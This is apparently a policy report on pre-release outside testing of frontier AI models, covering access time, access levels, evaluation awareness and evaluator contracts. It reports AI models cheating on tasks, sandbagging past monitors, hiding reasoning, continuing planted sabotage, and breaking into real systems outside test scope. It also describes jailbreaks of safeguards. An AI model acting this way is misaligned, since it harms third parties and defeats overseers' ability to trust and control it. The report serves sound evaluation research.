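Recent windows range from no access to more than five weeks. The Future of Life Institute has figures for several 2025 models, and the best evidence for 2026 comes from system cards and evaluators' reports. METR had 10 business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that UK AISI had no access to that model before release.

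| Model | Evaluator | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Whichever had longest | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Future of Life Institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Whichever had longest | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Future of Life Institute |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Whichever had longest | More than 5 weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less | Charnock and colleagues |
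| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | UK AISI | None | Ticong |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

The longest windows in the table rest on the weakest evidence. Many of the Future of Life Institute's figures, including its whole entry for xAI, come from companies' answers to a survey. xAI and Google didn't name their evaluators, so outsiders can't ask those evaluators how long they had. The figures also give the longest access that any one evaluator received, and others may have had much less. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

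In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought that no frontier company had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. xAI's survey answer contradicts this, and Google's may too, since five weeks contain 25 business days. This is probably because Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents, while the companies gave the institute unpublished information.

The 2026 figures are more reliable, but each covers only one evaluator. OpenAI also gave Astra to UK AISI and several private testers, some of whom may have had it longer than Apollo did. Seven entries are too few to show a trend, but none of the 2026 entries reaches the European figure.

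### What evaluators need besides time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of an evaluator's access: how much time the evaluator has, how much of the model the evaluator can examine, and what the developer discloses about the model.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access also lets them train the model further on their own data and see some of its internal numbers. These include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer one time in a thousand, a tester with black-box access needs thousands of replies to measure that rate, but a tester with log-probabilities can read it from a single query.

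White-box access lets testers see inside the model, including its activations (the values inside the network as it works on a prompt) and its gradients (which show how a small change to the model or the prompt would alter the output). They can then search systematically for a weakness instead of guessing which prompt will expose it.

The information given to testers can include what was in the training data, how the developer ran its own tests and how the safeguards work. Testers who know these things can check what the developer overlooked and judge whether its claims follow from its results.

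Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the level below it.

| Level | Examining the model | Information | Time | What testers can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, written reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, risky subjects in the training data, brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough level of ability |
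| AL2 | Log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, further training on testers' data | Detailed test methods and the settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Harmful abilities that prompts alone don't bring out, and how often rare behaviour occurs |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and the internal workings of the filters | Full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Hidden triggers, deliberate underperformance and other behaviour that shows only inside the model |

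They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to launch depends on the result. They match these levels to three standards in the EU Code, which are "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, but acknowledge that this is one interpretation of a vague text. Even AL1 assumes 20 business days, so METR's 10 days with Mythos 5.1 and Apollo's three with Astra were too short for it, whatever else the developers gave them.

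Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much risk to their secrets, since companies have already provided most of its parts separately. AL3 is further off, because when they wrote, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model. OpenAI went part of the way toward AL3 with Astra, giving four private companies a special interface for attacking the safeguards that showed the stage at which a safeguard had blocked each attempt.

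Good information from the developer can partly compensate for a short window. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR used its 10 days of access to run a few tests of its own. That was probably a better use of the time than repeating hundreds of benchmarks, but its conclusions depend heavily on whether Anthropic's numbers were accurate and complete.

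The substitution has limits in both directions. Evaluators who have only a few days may not have time to read what the developer sends them. If someone has planted a hidden trigger in a model, testers who can see its activations may find it, but testers who can only prompt the model could easily miss it, even if they have the entire training set.

### Refusals and written reasoning

A model's refusals can hide a large part of its ability. Astra scored 48 per cent on the laboratory-procedure test described above, and 63 per cent after OpenAI adjusted for the questions the model refused to answer. Both scores are above OpenAI's warning level of 36 per cent, so the refusals didn't affect whether Astra reached it, but they could for a model that scores closer to that level.

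Evaluators ask for a helpful-only model because turning off the developer's filters isn't enough when the model itself has also been trained to refuse. According to the Future of Life Institute, in 2025 Google gave outside testers Gemini 2.5 Pro with the filters off, while OpenAI and xAI also supplied either a helpful-only model or a base model, which has had only the first phase of training.

A helpful-only model differs slightly from the ordinary one, though, and doesn't always score higher. On three tests of biological prediction, the helpful-only version of Astra did a little better than the ordinary version on two and worse on the third. Testing a helpful-only model also can't show whether the safeguards work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, therefore tested four versions of Astra: a checkpoint close to the ordinary model, a helpful-only one, and two with safeguards.

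Evaluators also want to see the model's written reasoning. If a model fails to produce a dangerous protocol, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld the protocol. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it compared Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead.

However, written reasoning is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra often writes shorter reasoning than Sol and sometimes writes almost none. Astra can also control what it writes there much better. When OpenAI asked models to follow instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase letters, Astra complied 61 per cent of the time in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 16 per cent for Sol and 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it filled its reasoning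 with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide long chains of reasoning inside unrelated text, so its written reasoning is probably still useful to evaluators on hard problems that it can't solve without working through them. On easier tasks, an evaluator who finds nothing suspicious in the written reasoning has learned less than before. Access to the model's activations would help with these tasks, but outside evaluators generally don't get it.

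### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo found this in 41 per cent of its samples from Astra at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 51 per cent. Because of these rates and the short window, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

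Tests can understate or overstate a model's risk, because the model may behave well when it thinks someone is watching, or carelessly when it thinks nothing in the test is real. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that appeared to have open internet access, and the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. It also often considered whether the setting was a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the target is fake, the result is less worrying. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI launched the model.

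More realistic tests are one way to make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each continue them. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. Astra's better behaviour therefore doesn't seem to come only from test awareness that it expressed in its reasoning. An outside evaluator would struggle to copy this method, because only the developer has records of its employees' work.

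A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic looks for this with interpretability tools that examine the model's activations. It found that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figures for three slightly older Claude models were 32 to 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company published almost nothing about in what direction, or by how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

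The complaint is fair because a reader can't tell from the percentage alone how far to discount the results. An evaluator could estimate the effect by writing two versions of a scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing the model's behavior. With white-box access, the evaluator could also try to suppress the model's internal signs of test awareness and rerun the scenario. Either approach at least doubles the number of runs, and realistic scenarios take longer to write.

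The problem is smaller for tests of ability, where it matters little if a model detects that a practice network is fake, as long as it still uses its full ability to break in. But a model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, it could do so without setting off monitors designed to catch underperformance.

### An early checkpoint or the final version?

A longer window usually means testing an earlier checkpoint. If evaluators need 20 business days, the checkpoint they test will be about a month old at launch, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the released version may by then differ too much from it.

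Evaluators have had problems with both early and late access. METR (2026) dates its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September and says they concern an early snapshot. Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), which left time for further changes. Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra but had only three days with it.

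A developer may also change safeguards too late for an outside evaluator to check them before release. UK AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's protections against malicious cyber requests, and OpenAI then changed them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify, before the model went on sale, whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI said its other outside testers had confirmed the repair, which may be right, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

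A developer could avoid the problem by freezing the model for the whole window, but it would lose a month's improvements. It would lose less by splitting the window. Evaluators could spend the first 15 business days measuring abilities on an early checkpoint, since most abilities come from the long phases of training that are already over. They could spend the last five attacking the safeguards on the version the developer intends to launch, and repeat a sample of the ability tests to see whether the scores have changed.

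Some developers already do parts of this. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and final launch candidates of GPT-5, and xAI said it released the same version of Grok 4 that went through its last round of safety tests, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Evaluators would also need a rule for when a change is large enough to invalidate the earlier results. They could adapt one from the EU Code. It lets a developer treat a new model as similar to one that has already passed if its scores on quick benchmarks are at most negligibly higher and no known change to its design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk. Evaluators could compare a checkpoint with its final version in the same way in a day or two. If the final version failed the comparison, they would repeat the affected tests, and the developer would delay the launch until they finished.

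Retesting a repaired safeguard doesn't have to take long either. UK AISI's experts found the first way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so even two or three days with the final configuration would have given them a reasonable chance of finding another.

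## What have pre-release tests found, and did they change a release?

The public can compare an outside evaluator's results with the developer's response in at least twelve cases since 2024, including UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5. The developer repaired a safeguard in three of these cases, the evaluator broadly agreed with the developer's own risk rating in four, and nothing visible changed in five. No public evidence shows that any of the twelve tests delayed a release or restricted who could use the model.

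### Early tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-5

The American and British institutes first worked together on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. Each ran its own tests of the model's biological knowledge, hacking, programming and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). With software tools for biology research, the model could match human experts on some tasks, a result that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, stressed in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The American testers also got past the model's built-in refusals in most attempts, using jailbreaks (prompts designed for this purpose) that anyone could find online.

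Anthropic received these findings before the launch, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). It then released the model. NIST's overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published four weeks later, describes no change that Anthropic made in response. Weak refusals mattered less then because the model had less knowledge that could cause harm.

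The two institutes next tested OpenAI's o1, before its release on 5 December 2024. The American team gave it 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45 per cent of them, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. The best earlier model solved 35 per cent. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* presents these results as a measurement, not as advice on whether to launch. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI launched on schedule.

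In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. OpenAI held the same view. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks, meaning that it completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. But METR relied partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about how it had trained the model, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

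### Flaws that developers repaired in 2025

Tests of safeguards have had clearer effects than tests of ability. In September 2025 Anthropic described its work with CAISI and UK AISI on the classifiers that guard its models against misuse. Ticong reports that Anthropic gave government researchers internal security information and models at several stages of development, along with versions it never sold. The researchers found ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers missed them. In response, Anthropic changed its defences, including individual filters and the overall design of the classifiers.

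OpenAI published a similar account that month. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes.

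CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent gives only limited support for a sharing window, because its staff found the two flaws in the version that OpenAI had already released. They had used early access to learn how the system worked, which probably helped them find the flaws sooner but didn't protect the first users.

### Mythos Preview and the problem of early checkpoints

UK AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's commentary *That Mythos moment*. Its testers began with challenges in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025.

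Such challenges test one skill at a time, so UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment.

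UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It didn't claim more than that because nobody was defending the simulated networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might have got further.

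In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it restricted the model to selected partners because of its "large increase in capabilities", and doesn't credit an outside test. UK AISI's results supported that decision and may have made Anthropic more confident in it. Anthropic had also quite possibly already made up its mind, since its own staff had been using the model to find software flaws. Private groups had tested the model too. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, describes work by METR and the research group Epoch AI in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

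A month later, UK AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per test, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is stronger evidence of improvement. The essay *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes a substantial gap between the version UK AISI first reviewed and the final one. Anyone who had used the first results to decide who could safely have the model would have underestimated its capabilities.

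### Breaking Fable 5's safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with extra classifiers to block dangerous work in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, without some of those restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains the fullest public set of results from outside evaluators for any single launch.

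UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 on three ranges. The model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the newer Mythos Preview, but it couldn't finish Cooling Tower, which the older model had finished three times. UK AISI drew no strong conclusion from that failure. It also built a new range, Doing Life, with antivirus software on every machine and other basic defences. No model finished it, though Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model.

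UK AISI also attacked the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, it had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a longer attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish the attack. They described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window".

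Other outsiders attacked the same safeguards, or a very similar set that Anthropic had fitted to Claude Opus 4.8.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about 2 days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
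| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None succeeded |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | 5 days adapting one attack, about 5 on another method | One attack on a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | The classifiers, on a ransomware task | About 20 hours | None succeeded |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | None succeeded |

UK AISI's two or three days are better evidence about a capable attacker than the 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay people for working jailbreaks. The bounty results alone would make the safeguards seem nearly unbreakable, but participants couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after the classifier blocked them. UK AISI used both automated and manual methods.

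Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them. UK AISI got useful answers within hours, but it had no reliable way to run a complete attack when Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Testing was still going on at that point, and Anthropic promised to keep improving the safeguards. Fable returned in July with tighter safeguards, but this followed the US export controls, so outsiders can't tell how much UK AISI's work contributed.

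In one test, UK AISI wrote the opening steps of a task so that Mythos 5 appeared to have already started sabotaging someone's research, and then let it continue. The model carried on with the sabotage more often than earlier models did. Anthropic discounted this result because the model hadn't chosen the first steps itself, and kept its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour at "very low". That's a reasonable argument about how often the model would begin sabotage unprompted, but it's less reassuring about an agent that takes over a half-finished job from another agent, because it might be in much the same position.

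### When evaluators agree with the developer

METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 for a different risk, that it could automate AI research and speed up the development of more powerful models. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability, but didn't find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It also misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information.

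Anthropic included METR's results in its risk assessment and described them as consistent with its own conclusion. The results were consistent with that conclusion but only weakly confirmed it. METR's tests turned out to be too easy to show how capable the model was, and some of METR's confidence that progress was on trend came from evidence Anthropic had supplied.

METR's later reports on Anthropic's models follow a similar pattern. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again called METR's findings consistent with its own rating for AI research. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, in which its models had broken into real systems outside the test. The change did not come from an outside evaluator disagreeing with the company before launch.

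METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks and said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. This report isn't among the twelve cases because it can't confirm a rating.

The evaluations of Mythos 5.2 show that an evaluator's findings depend heavily on the information it can see. In September, METR had access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion at launch. Four days before the launch, however, METR published a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, it estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three.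 Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research.

The day after launch, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It said it based this decision on its expectations of future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. METR's broader assessment may have influenced the decision, but the evidence in that assessment came mostly from studying the company rather than from testing a model in the weeks before release.

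In outside tests of OpenAI's newest models, UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI then changed them. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with no visible change in response to what Apollo Research and UK AISI had found.

None of the twelve cases comes from Google. When it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google listed UK AISI and Apollo among the early testers, but the list doesn't show what they found or what Google did in response.

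### How the twelve cases divide

Each case in the next table is the work of one evaluator, or of several evaluators on the same release. METR and UK AISI are separate cases for Mythos 5 because they tested for different risks and their work had different outcomes.

| Outcome | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---:|
| Safeguard repaired | CAISI and UK AISI on Anthropic's classifiers (2025) and on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (2025); UK AISI on GPT-5.5 (2026) | 3 |
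| Release narrowed or delayed | None | 0 |
| Risk rating confirmed | METR on GPT-5 (2025), Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 (2026) | 4 |
| No visible effect | The two institutes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024); UK AISI on Mythos Preview and on Mythos 5 with Fable 5 (2026); Apollo and UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 5 |

Some of these cases could be classified differently. ChatGPT Agent might be excluded if only repairs made before release count. UK AISI's work on Mythos Preview could count as confirming a rating, since the results fit Anthropic's view that the model was unusually dangerous.

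The zero is the most surprising number, because developers restricted several releases in 2026. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 went only to selected partners. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, but a request would count here only if a test result had prompted it.

The closest example of a test narrowing a release comes from biology. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that expert graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might help people develop new biological weapons. The company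 decided that the model fell short of its formal threshold but still added classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research.

Outside experts took part in that exercise, but it was part of Anthropic's own assessment and doesn't show that a sharing window changed anything. Six teams is also a very small sample, and the 72.5 days is the graders' estimate, since no team did the work without the model.

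Pre-release tests could easily have led a company to narrow or delay a release. Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions, and a company can add a week of work or drop a feature without announcing it.

### What developers publish and what stays hidden

All twelve cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which may be unusually willing to respond to outside tests, or just to write about them. Either way, the cases are weak evidence of what would happen at xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer.

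Companies also have reasons to publish some kinds of results more readily than others. A developer looks responsible when its engineers fix a flaw that outsiders found, or when an evaluator agrees with its risk rating, but reporting a warning it ignored would be embarrassing. A model that a company abandoned after a bad test may never get a system card, so the public might never learn of the largest effect a test can have. Because the missing cases probably include both ignored warnings and cancelled launches, it is hard to say whether the count is too high or too low.

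A developer may have reviewed a report before it was published under an evaluator's name. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic then had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR wasn't paid for this work and discloses the arrangement, but readers can't see what, if anything, Anthropic changed. Governments also publish results selectively. The British institute's biology results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet never appeared alongside the American ones.

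Developers do sometimes publish bad news. Anthropic reported UK AISI's successful attack on Fable 5 in the same document as more flattering results. Outsiders can also check how well a company reports its tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that document with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. Such a review can catch vague or uncheckable claims, but it can't recover a result that the company left out.

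A clean result raises a separate problem, because the testers may simply have failed to draw out an ability that the model has. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model can carry out some dangerous task, and testers never report an ability that isn't there. If they would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time and they find nothing, the chance falls to:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent

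If evaluators would detect the ability only 30 per cent of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance that the model has it to about 7 per cent, which is hardly lower than before the test. Two evaluators can therefore both report that "we found no evidence of this ability" when one result is much more reassuring than the other. Few evaluators publish an estimate of how often they would have missed something.

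Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the threshold for new biological weapons, but he isn't convinced that this kind of biology test would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Each model scores a little higher than the last, and the company then has to judge whether the difference matters.

### What would show that a test changed a decision

Nobody can observe the release that would have happened without the test, but a developer could record its plans before the evaluators start. The record could include the launch date, who will get the model, which safeguards it will have and how risky the company thinks it is. If the final release differed, the developer could say which findings caused the change. To let others check that the plan wasn't rewritten afterwards, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of it in advance, as Anthropic did with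 unpatched software flaws, and reveal the text after launch.

The plan would be more informative if it included the results that would change it. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score on its biology tests would have crossed the threshold. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders scored each team's report out of 10 for feasibility, and none had ever scored above 3. If Anthropic had said beforehand that it would withhold the model at a score of 5, readers would know how close the decision was. Without such a number, the company can explain almost any score after the fact.

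For safeguards, evaluators could run the same attack on the version they first received and on the released version. If the attack works only on the first, the developer has repaired something. The evaluators should also try variations, because a developer can block one prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. To tell whether the window led to the repair, they would need to know whether the developer's own staff had already found the flaw, which a dated list of the company's internal findings would show.

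Testing a model after release can also suggest what earlier testing would have found. UK AISI, for example, was due to receive Mythos 5.1 only after its release. If its testers find a serious weakness in their first week, they would probably have found it in a week before launch too, provided that the safeguards and their testing methods hadn't changed much. One model would be weak evidence, but if evaluators recorded their first-week findings for twenty or thirty releases, they could estimate how many serious flaws testers would usually find during a sharing window before the public gets the model.

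## What must developers, evaluators and agencies agree beforehand?

Evaluators can publish a record of their first-week findings only if their contracts allow it. Those contracts also set which tests they may run, whether the developer may read their prompts, and whom they may warn about a dangerous result. Lawyers can easily spend longer negotiating these terms than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, so both sides need to agree on them before the evaluators' access begins.

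| Subject of the clause | What the developer fears | What the evaluator fears |
|---|---|---|
| What is shared, and on whose servers | Theft of the model or its design | Too little access to reach a conclusion |
| Permitted tests | Damage to real systems, or misuse of an unrestricted model | A ban on the tests most likely to find something |
| Legal protection | Blame for an evaluator's accident | A lawsuit, or losing its account |
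| Prompts and outputs | Having no record if someone misuses the model | The developer learning the test |
| Ownership of methods | Paying for work that helps a rival | Losing the right to reuse its own test |
| Publication | Leaked secrets or a misleading report | A veto over bad news |
| Payment | Paying for a report that nobody trusts | Depending on the company it judges |
| Dangerous findings | Public alarm before it can check the result | Having to keep quiet |

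### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard. Evaluators must at least be free to send the model any questions they like, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests. They must also control the evaluation's scope and methods, and how they present the results.

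A developer that controls how test results are reported can pick the headline figure that suits it, and the possible figures can differ enormously. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust.

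The AEF-1 standard requires enough technical access for the test in question, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. They still expect such shared standards to save both sides time in negotiations.

The standard also covers only one evaluation at a time and assumes that the evaluator already has access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, funding or models never became more than partly independent. METR and Apollo have far more money than most of those teams, but a developer can still deny them access to its next model after an unwelcome report. A contract that covers several releases would reduce that risk.

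### Servers, permitted tests and accidents

Evaluators can learn trade secrets even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Log-probabilities, for example, can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally pass one company's know-how to another. They suggest accounts that expire automatically and supervised rooms for reading sensitive documents.

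OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms. Evaluators get the version meant for the public by default, and a helpful-only model or private information, under stricter security, when a test requires it. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have their own security procedures and to agree to protect commercial secrets. It also commits developers to background checks on employees and contractors who might be able to read or alter unreleased weights.

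Two accidents in the summer of 2026 showed that the contract has to define the permitted tests precisely. According to OpenAI (2026), UK AISI told AI agents to break into three connected simulated networks and listed the systems they could attack. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but didn't tell them what else they could do online. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly visible and registered accounts with outside providers. It also made a server containing attack code accessible from the public internet. The attack failed, and UK AISI stopped the tests about an hour after it detected the activity.

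The other accident happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but had connected the test to the internet by mistake. The name of a fictional target coincidentally matched a real web address, and a model broke into that site.

OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, internet access, isolation and the conditions for stopping a test. Banning internet access would be safer but would make the test less like a real attack. A contract could instead let agents download tools from approved sites but forbid them to open accounts or use any password they find outside the simulated network.

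A contract can protect an evaluator from claims by the developer but not by third parties. OpenAI, for example, can authorise Irregular to attack OpenAI's own systems, but not someone else's website. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and the White House order of June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to do so. If a misconfigured test reached an outside website, prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, but the site's owner might still want compensation. The developer and evaluator should therefore agree in advance who would pay it and who would notify the owner.

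Researchers without a contract have less protection. A developer's ordinary terms of use may forbid the attacks that a safety test requires, so they can lose their accounts or face legal threats. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test in good faith. Evaluators in a sharing window could also benefit from a written promise of this kind, because they may accidentally go slightly beyond the agreed scope.

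### Who keeps the prompts and owns the tests?

Under the EU Code, a developer may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs from an outside evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. A developer that kept the prompts could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and that model would score well without being safer. The developer could also prepare a rebuttal before the evaluator has finished interpreting the results.

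OpenAI offers evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", so they may have to ask for it. The EU rule puts the burden on developers, but only those that have signed the code. Evaluators can also give permission for part of the work. When attacking a safeguard, for instance, they will usually want the developer to see the successful attacks so it can fix the weakness.

However, developers have good reason to want records, because someone at the evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a real cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging who connected and what they did. As a compromise, the developer could record the account, the time and the volume of use, while the evaluator keeps the full transcripts for an agreed period and hands over the relevant ones if misuse is suspected.

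Ownership of the tests is harder to settle. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the evaluator's work product counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and the evaluator promises to use it only for OpenAI. Read literally, this means a company that invented a new hacking test during a paid evaluation couldn't run it on Anthropic's next model. A separate clause lets evaluators use their work for non-commercial research and publication, subject to approval, but it doesn't clearly cover paid testing for a rival.

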